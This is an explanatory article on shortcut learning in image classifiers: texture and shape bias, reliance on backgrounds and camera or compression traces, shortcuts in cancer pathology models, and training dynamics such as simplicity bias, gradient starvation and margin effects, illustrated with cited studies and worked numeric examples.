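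In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that conclusion. They point out that the "texture" in these pictures also included colours and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so there was more of it than of the shape. The people in the study answered by clicking on icons of the objects' silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to choose the shape. A network that prefers one cue when two conflict also might not depend on that cue in an ordinary photograph.

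So they removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. They used 50 ordinary photographs from each of 16 categories, such as airplanes and knives, and tested 20 people and 12 networks. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles. Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. The table gives the accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of the accuracy on the originals.

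| | 3 × 3 tiles | 6 × 6 tiles | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. When they removed two cues at once, the networks also did best if shape remained. But by the team's own measures, the 6 by 6 tiles left only 18% of the shape, while the filter left about 52% of the texture. The tiles also add artificial edges, which could themselves confuse a network. A larger drop in accuracy with the tiles therefore doesn't prove that local shape matters more than texture.

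Comparing people and networks on the same altered pictures avoids part of this problem. When the texture was smoothed, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%. This network relied more than people did on both texture and local shape, so the 2025 results weaken the claim that networks rely more on texture than on shape, but not the claim that they rely on texture more than people do.

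With the 3 by 3 tiles, people kept nearly all their accuracy even though the outline was in pieces, so they don't need an object's overall shape to recognise it in an ordinary photograph. To test whether people can use overall shape when a network can't, researchers have to remove all the other cues.

### Can they recognise an outline?

The evidence on silhouettes is mixed. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) found that networks trained only to recognise objects in photographs became sensitive to small differences in shape and could predict people's judgements of shape. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* reports that networks in the same research classified about 40% of silhouettes correctly, which is far better than guessing, so they had learned something about shape.

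Trained classifiers may have learned only about the pieces of an object's shape. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* attributes the networks' partial success with shape to short stretches of edge and the relations between them. The networks it tested couldn't classify simple outline drawings, and they did poorly on glass ornaments that people easily recognise as animals. The researchers also scrambled the parts of silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly, which kept many of the local edges but destroyed the overall shape. From this and a related test, they concluded that the networks had access to local contours but apparently not to global shape. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, reached a similar conclusion using animal silhouettes with rearranged parts.

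A much larger comparison appeared in *iScience* in September 2026. According to the news agency dpa's report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and their colleagues tested people and more than 200 networks on 240 altered pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some were black silhouettes, and some showed only a texture, such as fur without an outline. Others were filled with many small copies of an object, which preserved its details but not the overall outline. No network matched people's pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone.

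In a follow-up, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named them easily, but most of the networks failed, giving answers such as "crossword puzzle", "chain mail" and "nematode" for cats and butterflies. All three are ImageNet classes, and a small repeated pattern is a good clue to the first two. Networks trained on pictures and text together were generally more like people, but they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue.

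Almost no photograph of a cat shows it as a black shape or a field of crosses, so ordinary training gives a network little reason to learn to recognise cats in either form. The failure therefore shows that the networks hadn't learned to use global shape by itself, but not that texture decides their answers on ordinary photographs.

The balance between the two cues also varies with the test. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) reports results for five leading networks on pictures that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another. The networks' answers matched the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, a slight preference for shape. By comparison, people told to go by shape were right in 87% of trials. People told to go by texture were right in only 56%, so they found texture the harder cue.

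### Is it the architecture or the training?

Researchers also disagree about what causes the texture bias. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that it comes from the design of ordinary convolutional networks, in which each detector covers only a small area. Kayyam thinks that more data or altered training pictures won't overcome this, and that researchers need new designs that can combine information from across the whole picture.

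The two versions of ResNet-50 in the table are evidence against the strongest form of this argument. They have the same design, but the one trained with a modern procedure kept more than twice as much accuracy after the 6 by 6 shuffle. That procedure altered the training pictures more strongly, sometimes in ways that resemble shuffling tiles, so the improvement may come partly from training on similar pictures. Design seems to matter too, since EfficientNet and some other convolutional networks remained very sensitive to the shuffled tiles.

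Doshi (2025) found that standard convolutional networks trained to recognise objects don't join aligned pieces of edge into a long contour, as people do, but can learn to with further training. This suggests that the networks' design allows them to join contours, but that naming objects doesn't require it. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, found that networks can judge three-dimensional shape as accurately as people if they train on sequences of views and information about how the viewer moved. These networks differ from ordinary classifiers in more than one way, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training task.

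Burgert and colleagues also trained the same ResNet-50 architecture on different kinds of pictures. The networks trained on everyday photographs depended most on local shape. Removing colour usually hurt performance much more on medical images, and networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures depended more on texture. Colour helps to identify many skin conditions and tissue samples, while fields and residential areas differ more in their surface patterns than in their outlines. The networks seem to have learned whichever cues separated their classes, although the kind of picture changed along with the classes.

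## When does the background become evidence?

Like any other cues, grass, snow and water help a classifier only if they differ between the classes it has to separate. The figures in this table are invented, and the two animals in each pair are equally common.

| Choice | Setting | Share of first animal's photographs | Share of second animal's photographs | Likelihood ratio | Probability of first animal from the setting alone |
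|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow or camel | Grass | 80% | 5% | 16 | 94% |
| Husky or malamute | Snow | 40% | 44% | 0.91 | 48% |

The background helps a classifier tell two classes apart when it appears more often with one than with the other. Grass in a photo is almost enough to tell a cow from a camel, but snow does little to distinguish a husky from a malamute if people photograph both sled dogs in much the same places.

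The value of the background also depends on how much of the animal is visible. Suppose a bush hides most of an animal standing on grass, and the visible parts are four times as common in camel photographs as in cow photographs. If the cues are independent within each class, the odds of "cow" are 16 × 1/4, or 4 to 1, so the probability is 80%. If the whole animal is visible and its shape is 1,000 times as common in camel photographs, the grass only raises the probability of "cow" from 0.1% to 1.6%.

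The background is useful when a network is unsure about the object, which can happen because the picture is unclear or because the network's detectors are weak. A network with poor detectors for humps and muzzles will be unsure even about a camel in full view, so using the grass can lower its loss more than it would for a network with good detectors.

### When is it right to use the background?

In this collection, four out of five photographs of a half-hidden animal on grass show cows, so 80% is the correct probability for a cow. The best possible predictor would therefore use the grass too, just as the best classifier of dogs and cats used the outdoor setting.

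Now suppose a zoo keeps equal numbers of cows and camels, all on grass, and uses the same classifier without retraining it. The correct probability of "cow" for the half-hidden animal is now 20%, but the classifier still gives 80%, so its rule has become a shortcut.

Whether a classifier should use the background depends on where people intend to use it. If a camera always watches the same pasture, the scenery is legitimate evidence as long as the same animals graze there. If biologists want to move the camera, or a hospital wants to sell its classifier to other hospitals, they need a rule that also works in the new locations.

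People use context too. Geirhos and colleagues note that people react faster to objects in their expected surroundings, but that missing context affects their answers much less than a network's. People may also need the background when an object is blurry or distorted. The best predictor in the cow and camel example behaves in roughly the same way, relying heavily on the grass when the animal is half hidden and hardly at all when it is in full view.

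### What happens when researchers swap the backgrounds?

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much ordinary classifiers depend on backgrounds. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad groups: dogs, birds, vehicles, reptiles, carnivores, insects, instruments, primates and fish. They then used a program to cut out the objects and paste them onto other backgrounds.

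Pasting leaves rough edges, which could confuse a network by themselves. Xiao and colleagues therefore compared a network's accuracy on two kinds of pasted picture. In one, the new background came from another picture in the same class, so a dog might move from one lawn to another. In the other, it came from a class chosen at random, so a dog might appear underwater. The difference in accuracy measures how much the network depends on a suitable background.

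The table shows results for two versions of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes and the other on the nine groups. Random guessing would give 11% accuracy.

| Test pictures | Trained on 1,000 classes | Trained on nine groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from the same group | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random group | 76.3% | 75.6% |
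| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

An unsuitable background lowered the first network's accuracy by 6.0 percentage points and the second's by 14.3. Across all the designs tested, the drop was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on 1,000 classes and 13 to 22 for those trained on nine groups.

Networks trained on backgrounds alone got 40% to 50% of new pictures right, so the backgrounds contain information about the class. Some of that accuracy may come from the object, because the size of the area it was removed from is a clue to the class. Even a network trained only on cut-out objects against black got about 23% of the background-only pictures right.

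Black is also an unusual background. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tests cut-out objects on black, on white and on random noise in which coarse patterns are stronger than fine ones, as in photographs. If a network fails on all three, the choice of replacement background is less likely to be the cause.

Xiao and colleagues also reported that a network trained on the original pictures needed the background to classify 35% of them correctly, meaning that it failed when the same object appeared on a random background. This figure may overstate the background's role, because some of the failures could come from cutting and pasting the objects.

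For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network assign the background's group instead of the object's. The most misleading insect background did this to 52% of the objects that weren't insects. These figures come from searching many backgrounds for the worst case, while the gap of 6 to 22 points describes an ordinary mismatch.

Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to be better at using both the object and its surroundings. They were usually better at classifying backgrounds alone, and they also tended to lose less accuracy when the background didn't match the object.

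Xiao and colleagues tested most directly whether a network learns to use backgrounds only when they differ between classes. They removed that difference by training a network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. This network classified only 15% of background-only pictures correctly, and its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five test sets with different backgrounds. It did 17.3 points better on random backgrounds than a network trained on the original pictures, but somewhat worse on the original pictures.

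Both networks were trained with labels and a discriminative loss, so such a loss isn't enough to make a network rely on backgrounds; the backgrounds also have to predict the labels.

### Do shared habitats weaken the cue?

The husky and malamute example suggests that a classifier should depend less on backgrounds when its classes share a habitat. Xiao and colleagues considered a similar explanation for the smaller gap in networks trained on 1,000 classes. Finer classes might force a network to rely on the object, because related classes may have similar backgrounds.

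To test this, they trained networks on the same pictures, from 16 ImageNet classes in each of the nine groups, using between nine and 144 labels. The finest labels reduced the accuracy lost to an unsuitable background by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. Using more training pictures made no noticeable difference either, so it remains unclear why networks trained on the whole of ImageNet depend less on backgrounds.

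The small effect is consistent with the prediction about shared habitats. A network with 144 classes still has to distinguish dogs from fish, and water is as useful for that as before. The test also used backgrounds from other groups, which are the ones that should still matter. Since networks learn coarse distinctions first, they might start using backgrounds to separate dogs from fish before they learn much about breeds.

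A better test would train one network only on animals from the same habitat and another on animals from different habitats, then place the animals in both sets against new backgrounds. Until then, the prediction is only an inference from the arithmetic. It may also fail for some classes that seem closely related. Huskies and chihuahuas are both dogs, but people probably photograph huskies on snow more often.

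### Why did new camera locations cause so many errors?

In the camera-trap study described earlier, the error rate more than doubled at new locations. The scenery could help a classifier at familiar locations, because each had its own mix of species. If most pictures from one canyon show coyotes, the canyon wall is evidence for "coyote". At a new location, that evidence is missing or misleading.

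The overall mix of species was similar at the familiar and new locations, so Beery and colleagues think a difference in that mix probably doesn't explain the errors. Training on more pictures of the same scenes barely helped. Accuracy on cropped animals at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the pictures from each familiar location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. The team estimates that a species needs about 10,000 training examples to be recognized as well at new locations as it is at familiar ones with 500.

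Scores fell less after the move for programs that had to find the animals and draw boxes around them, from about 77 to 71 out of 100. This may be because the scenery at a location is good evidence for which species lives there, but much weaker evidence for where in the picture an animal is standing.

Moving to a different region is a harder test, but we learn less from it about backgrounds in particular. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes falls catastrophically in new regions, both because the backgrounds change and because species appear that were not in the training data. Both causes also apply to the comparison between regions in *WildIng*, so a classifier's errors there can't all be due to the backgrounds.

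### Waterbirds and the husky in the snow

Researchers who want to control the correlation exactly often use Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020. They built it by pasting birds onto pictures of water or land. The classifier has to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, and most birds in the training set appear on the background that suits them. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the numbers:

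| Bird | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

About 95% of each kind of bird appears on its usual background, which makes water 19 times as common among the waterbirds as among the landbirds. A classifier that used only the background would get about 95% of the training pictures right, but it would misclassify every landbird on water and every waterbird on land.

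Average accuracy can hide this kind of failure, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. Roder and Schweighofer trained two classifiers from a ResNet-50 pretrained on other pictures, one with all four groups and one without the 240 exceptions.

| Training pictures | Overall test accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 93.6% | 74.9% |
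| Only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water | 68.4% | 33.4% |

When trained on all four groups, the network must have used the birds as well as the background, because otherwise its worst-group accuracy would have been close to zero. Removing the 5% of training pictures in which the background didn't match the bird cut that accuracy by more than half. Without those pictures, the background predicts the label as well as the bird does.

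Waterbirds isolates this problem unusually well, but the dataset is artificial. In real photographs, birds cast reflections and stand partly behind reeds, and few real collections divide so neatly into two backgrounds. Researchers can use Waterbirds to show that a network uses the background when the correlation is strong, but not to measure how often such correlations occur in ordinary photographs.

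The same caution applies to the best-known example of a background shortcut, a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. Marco Ribeiro and his colleagues deliberately trained it on biased pictures, with snow behind the wolves but not the huskies, to test whether an explanation of its decisions would help people notice the fault. The example shows how a classifier can fail, but it isn't evidence that ordinary classifiers confuse huskies with wolves.

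### Do current models still depend on backgrounds?

Roder and Schweighofer also tested three large models that hadn't trained on Waterbirds: CLIP, which learned from captions; SAM 3, a 2025 model that outlines the objects a user names; and Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a 2025 language model that accepts pictures and can reason before it answers. They told Qwen to ignore the background.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
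|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.0% | 31.5% |
| SAM 3 | 64.1% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 86.5% | 70.6% |

Even with that instruction, Qwen scored 16 points lower on its worst group than overall. This suggests that the background still influenced it, but the gap could also come from birds that are hard to assign to either category. CLIP was wrong on 40% of all the pictures, so it may have had trouble with the word "waterbird". To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to show each model the same bird on both backgrounds and count how often its answer changed. The results don't cover the strongest models released in 2026.

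A more recent experiment follows a background's influence through the layers of a classifier. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, take a picture such as a bird on water and make a copy with the background removed or replaced. They run both through the same network. At a chosen layer, they take the activations that correspond to the background in the original and replace them with those from the copy. They then let the network finish and measure how much of the background's effect has gone:

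$$W = \frac{z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{replaced}}}{z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{copy}}}$$

Each $z$ is the logit for the class that the network chose for the original picture. Suppose the logit for "waterbird" is 8 with the water and 5 without it. If replacing the background's activations at an early layer lowers the logit to 5.3, then $W$ is 0.9 and the replacement removes most of the water's effect. If the same replacement at a later layer lowers the logit only to 7.7, $W$ is 0.1.

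Wang and Lu found that $W$ stays high at first and then collapses. Before the collapse, the differences between the two runs begin to spread beyond the background area. By the later layers, activations in the area of the bird can contain information about the water, so blanking out the background in those layers is too late to remove it.

In the paper's subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, "removed" means that the experimenters replaced activations inside the network, not that they edited the water out of the picture. The experiment included only pictures in which the cue had a clear effect on the logit, so it can show how the cue's influence spreads but not how common it is.

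### Can an invisible background be evidence?

A classifier can use cues that people can't see. A camera's lens and sensor leave traces in a picture, as does software that resizes, sharpens or compresses it. JPEG compression, for example, discards fine detail. If photographs of one class tend to come from different cameras or websites than photographs of another, these traces can help the classifier tell the classes apart.

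In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether features keep traces of how a picture was processed. They studied 47 visual encoders, networks that turn pictures into features for other programs to use. Some had trained on ImageNet labels, some on captions and some on pictures alone. The team compressed, sharpened or resized pictures by various amounts, then trained linear probes to recover the setting from the features. On ImageNet pictures, probes using the best caption-trained encoders were more than 80% accurate for each type of processing, while guessing would be 17% accurate for compression and 33% for sharpening and resizing.

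It is harder to test fairly whether the features reveal the camera, because a probe could infer the camera from the subject of the picture. People may photograph birds and dinner with different cameras. The researchers therefore covered the central 95% of each picture, which left too little for the encoders to recognise the subject. A probe could still identify the manufacturer more than 20% of the time with every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30% with some, compared with 11% for guessing.

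The traces also affected how well the encoders worked for image search. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They then used each encoder's features to search for the partner of a given photograph. When the other photographs in the search came from the same type of camera as the given one, some encoders that otherwise found nearly every partner found fewer than 85% of them. An encoder's features could be more similar for two different objects photographed with the same type of camera than for one object photographed with both.

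This setup was deliberately difficult. In a more realistic test, the team gave the training pictures random processing settings and classified pictures by their nearest neighbours. Accuracy was typically only slightly lower than when all the pictures had the same setting. An encoder can therefore contain a clear trace of the processing that seldom changes its answer, unless the trace is correlated with particular classes.

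*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, tested whether such correlations cause the traces to persist. The researchers randomly assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They then recompressed the training pictures, using the class's own combination for a chosen share and a random combination for the rest. If every picture has its class's combination, knowing the combination alone narrows 1,000 classes to about 45.

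When the compression settings were unrelated to the classes, a probe could predict them from the network's features only slightly better than by guessing. The probe became more accurate as the correlation grew stronger. The network's own accuracy rose on test pictures with the same link between class and compression, but fell on ordinary test pictures, especially when the correlation was strong. The network had learned to use compression as a cue to the class, like the grass in the zoo.

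The researchers also tested the layers separately. In every network, early layers already contained much information about the compression. Some of it disappeared in the later layers of a network trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but the later layers of a network trained with a strong correlation kept it and made it easier to recover. Early layers may thus detect compression whatever the labels are, but whether the trace survives to the last layer depends on whether it helps separate the classes.

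The natural correlation between classes and JPEG settings in the standard ImageNet training set is weak. Stojnić and colleagues measured it at 0.047, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). They found a stronger association, 0.067, in the full collection, and networks trained on that collection were also more sensitive to compression. But the full collection differs in many other ways, including its size, so the controlled experiment is much better evidence.

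Captions can create the same problem. The team grouped the captions in a large collection of web pictures into 6,238 topics and found, for instance, that pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They then trained networks with CLIP's loss on three equally large selections from this collection, with weaker, natural and stronger correlations between topics and camera settings. The stronger the correlation, the more the camera interfered with recognition. The selections also contained different pictures, so this comparison isolates the effect of the correlation less well than the one with JPEG settings.

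Replacing the photographs with generated pictures, which don't come from a camera, didn't solve the problem. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on pictures made by Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text, and compressed them all in the same way. The network was still about as sensitive to compression and resizing as one trained on real photographs. The researchers suggest that the generator had learned to reproduce the traces in its own training pictures.

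These findings also suggest how a change of camera could have contributed to the errors in the camera-trap study. The cameras used infrared light at some locations and a white flash at others, and cropping a picture to the animal doesn't remove the traces the camera leaves.

### A shortcut inside the tissue

In medicine, a cue can be part of the tissue that doctors want the classifier to examine. Pathologists study thin slices of tumours under a microscope, and researchers train networks to predict from images of these slices whether a tumour has a particular genetic mutation. In a March 2026 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues tested such networks on more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer.

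One of the mutations in the study affects a gene called BRAF and often occurs together with microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA. Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"*, which republished the University of Warwick's account of the study, explains that a network can predict the mutation by recognising signs of the instability, without detecting any effect of the mutation itself.

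Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of tumours have the instability, and that the mutation occurs in 80% of those and in 20% of the others. A network that detects only the instability will be right about the mutation 80% of the time. But it gives the same answer for every tumour with the instability, so it can't help a doctor decide which of those tumours have the mutation.

Dawood and colleagues made this kind of comparison by testing the networks within subgroups where the correlated feature no longer varied, such as only tumours with the instability or only high-grade breast cancers. Accuracy fell substantially, which is good evidence that much of the networks' overall accuracy came from the correlated features. But even the best possible predictor would do worse within a subgroup unless the mutation had visible effects of its own, so the drop isn't evidence that the networks used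 those features badly.

For certain predictions, the networks were right just over 80% of the time, while tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess, was right around 75% of the time. The researchers therefore want new systems to be compared with simple clinical measures and checked separately within each subgroup of patients before routine use.

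## Why does training settle on the easy cue?

When a bush hides most of a camel, the grass helps a classifier because the visible parts of the animal leave the answer uncertain. But in Waterbirds, the bird alone determines the label. A network that ignored the background could classify every training picture correctly and bring the loss as close to zero as one that relied on it, so something other than the labels and the loss must make training favour one solution over the other.

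### Simple features first

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) attributes the reliance on easy cues to simplicity bias, a tendency to use the simplest feature that predicts the labels. In its experiments, each input contains several features, any one of which is enough to classify every input correctly. The simplest feature separates the two classes with a single cut, for example with all high values in one class. In the more complex features, the classes alternate in five or seven bands along a line, so separating them takes several cuts.

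When the researchers scrambled the simplest feature across the test inputs, the trained networks did no better than guessing. Scrambling all the complex features instead made no difference, however many there were. Likewise, when images joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, ResNet-50 and three other image networks used only the digit, although the photograph was just as reliable a cue.

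This is harder to apply to ordinary photographs, because counting cuts doesn't tell us whether a lake is simpler than a duck. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations use partly artificial data because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature.

Hermann and Lampinen, in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), used a measure that doesn't need such a definition. They generated pictures of objects, each with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and trained probes on networks whose weights were still random. Colour was the easiest property to read from the activations, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained networks on labels that two properties predicted perfectly, as if every triangle were red and every red object a triangle. After training, colour was still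 easier to read than shape, and shape easier than texture.

A network's random starting weights can therefore make some cues easier to learn than others. The order depends on the pictures. Shape was easier to learn than texture here, whereas networks trained on ImageNet rely on texture more than people do.

### How one cue starves another

The gradient that shapes a network's features shrinks as the network becomes confident, so a network that becomes confident using an easy cue may get too little training signal to learn a harder one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) is named after this effect.

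Suppose every cow in a collection stands on grass and every camel on sand. A linear classifier receives one measurement of the background (+3 for grass, −3 for sand) and one of the animal's shape (+1 for a cow, −1 for a camel). Both weights start at zero. In each training step, a weight changes in proportion to the size of its measurement times $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class.

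The background's weight is therefore always three times the shape's. Because its measurement is also three times as large, the background contributes nine times as much to the score as the shape does. When the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 99%, the score is 4.6, of which 4.1 comes from the background and 0.5 from the shape. The push is now a fiftieth of its initial strength. For a cow on sand, the score is 0.5 − 4.1, about −3.7, and the probability of "cow" is only 2.5%. Without the background, training would have continued until the shape alone contributed 4.6.

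In a deep network, the hard cue can fall even further behind, because the network also needs the gradient to learn to detect the shape.

*Gradient Starvation* proposes a remedy called spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large logits. For two classes with a single score $z$, the loss becomes

$$L = \log(1 + e^{-yz}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}z^2$$

where $y$ is +1 or −1 depending on the correct class, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This discourages the network from becoming ever more confident about pictures that it already classifies easily, and is meant to let it learn its features more evenly.

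It wouldn't help with our cows and camels, though. The background and the shape agree in every picture, so every training step changes their weights in the ratio of 3 to 1, whatever function of the score we use as the loss. A different loss could change that ratio only if the two cues disagreed in some pictures.

### A wide margin can favour the background

If the collection does include cows on sand, a classifier that relies on the background alone will get them wrong. But training may still produce a classifier that uses the background. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent leads a linear classifier, apart from overall scale, to the smallest weights that give every training picture a score of at least 1 in the correct direction. These weights also give the largest margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training picture.

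Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, start with a case in which this does no harm. Cows and camels each appear on both grass and sand, and the pictures differ only in the animal's shape and the background. If $s$ is the weight on shape and $b$ is the weight on background, a cow on grass scores $s + b$ and a cow on sand scores $s - b$. Both scores must be at least 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy this are $s = 1$ and $b = 0$. The classifier therefore ignores the background, even if 99% of the cows are on grass.

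Real pictures also contain incidental details, which change the result. Suppose a collection has 49 cows on grass, 49 camels on sand, one cow on sand and one camel on grass. The shape again measures +1 or −1, but the background measures +10 or −10 because it fills more of the picture. The cow on sand has a gate behind it, and the camel on grass has a tourist beside it. Each detail measures 10 in its own picture and 0 in the others.

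| Rule | Weight on shape | Weight on background | Weight on each detail | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Background, with the exceptions memorised | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.33 |
| Largest possible margin | 0.083 | 0.092 | 0.183 | 3.48 |

The weight on the tourist is negative because the tourist has to count towards "camel". All three rules classify all 100 pictures correctly, but the third has the largest margin. In that rule, the background contributes 0.92 to an ordinary picture's score and the shape contributes 0.08. A new picture of a cow on sand, without a gate, scores 0.08 − 0.92 = −0.84, so the classifier labels it a camel.

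The classifier relies on the background here because the background is a strong signal, so a small weight on it has a large effect, and because there are only two exceptions to memorise. If the background measured only 1, the classifier would get the new cow right, but only just. It would also get the cow right if there were 26 exceptions instead of two, each with its own detail. The number of ordinary pictures doesn't matter, so 98,000 of them would give the same answer as 98.

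Nagarajan and colleagues call this kind of imbalance a geometric skew. They also describe a statistical skew, which arises because training stops after a limited time. An example is the earlier set of pictures without incidental details, with measurements of 1 for both cues and 90% of the animals on their usual background. The best classifier ignores the background, but training approaches that classifier very slowly. After 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 1, the background's weight is about 17% of the shape's, and after a million steps it is still about 8%.

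They prove that linear classifiers don't rely on the spurious feature if neither skew is present, at least in tasks where the core feature predicts the label perfectly and a few other conditions hold.

### Is the margin really to blame?

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, argue that the preference for large margins is wrong for tasks like recognising birds. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 measurements each. One measurement always gave the correct label. Another was ten times as strong but matched the label in only 90% of the examples, and the other 298 were random noise.

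The classifier got every training example right, with a loss of about a billionth. In the test data, the strong cue matched the label only 10% of the time, and accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing. The classifier was right on about 90% of the examples where the strong cue was correct and about 30% where it was misleading.

The noise had the same role as the gate and the tourist. If we square an example's 298 noise values and add them up, we get about 298. If we instead multiply each value by the corresponding one from another example, the positive and negative products largely cancel, and the total is typically about 17 in either direction. A classifier can therefore use the noise to correct its answer on one exception with little effect on the other examples. The classifier did this with fewer weights than training examples, so the failure doesn't require an excess of weights.

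Puli and colleagues propose losses that fall until the score reaches a chosen threshold and then increase as the score goes past it. These losses push the network to give all its training examples about the same score. In the linear task, a classifier that gives every example exactly the same score in the correct direction must rely only on the perfect cue, because no combination of the strong cue and the noise can do this for 1,000 examples at once. On several image and text tasks, the new losses reduced shortcut learning without requiring labels for the shortcuts in the training data.

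Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, accept that large margins can contribute but show that they aren't the only cause. They analyse linear networks trained with squared error, which already penalises a score for being too high. Adding a penalty on large logits to this loss doesn't change the classifier's decisions. With cross-entropy, a very strong penalty leads to the same decisions as squared error, and those decisions can still depend on the shortcut.

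In their analysis, the data form clusters, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. If the average pictures of the clusters point in unrelated directions and each has a length of 1, the weight on a cluster's direction has the size

$$\frac{\pi}{\sigma^2 + \pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the cluster's share of the pictures and $\sigma^2$ is how much the pictures within a cluster vary. Suppose that cows on grass make up 45% of the collection and cows on sand 5%. If $\sigma^2$ is 1, the larger cluster gets 6.5 times the weight of the smaller one. If it is 0.01, the ratio is only 1.2. The classifier favours the common cluster much more when the pictures within each cluster vary a lot, as photographs do.

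Lim and colleagues also tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and a collection of celebrity faces. They calculated that "shortcut labels" matched the patterns the network learns fastest more closely than the true labels did. But they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions, so it isn't surprising that these labels were easy for it to learn. Their mathematical results also cover only linear networks and simple clusters.

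### Predictive or merely available?

Training can favour a cue because it is reliable or because it is easy to use. Hermann and Lampinen tested these against each other by training a small network on strings of ones and zeros that contained an easy cue and a hard one. A single layer could read the easy cue, while the hard one required combining several digits in a way no single layer can. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did.

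When the easy cue was right 80% of the time, the network already relied more on it than on the hard cue. If the two cues make their mistakes independently, the hard cue is right in 69% of the cases where they disagree, so always following the hard cue would be more accurate. The network had only 256 training examples, though, and with more it might have learned the hard cue better.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call the two properties predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably a cue indicates the label. Availability covers whatever makes a network more likely to use the cue than its predictivity would justify, such as how strongly it appears in the input. To measure the difference, they compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data. This matters because the best classifier may use the less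 reliable cue too, as our example with the half-hidden camel showed. They define shortcut bias as

$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance of the network} - \text{reliance of the best classifier}$$

where reliance is how closely the answers follow the shortcut minus how closely they follow the core cue.

One experiment used data with a core cue that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was less reliable but amplified. With enough amplification, networks preferred the shortcut. For example, they were clearly biased toward it when it was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong. Deeper networks were more biased, and networks that could compute only linear functions had little bias.

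The same thing happened with pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where the two colours were the cues. ResNet-18 tended to follow the larger object, even when that object's colour was the less reliable cue. This tendency could help explain why networks use backgrounds so readily, since backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

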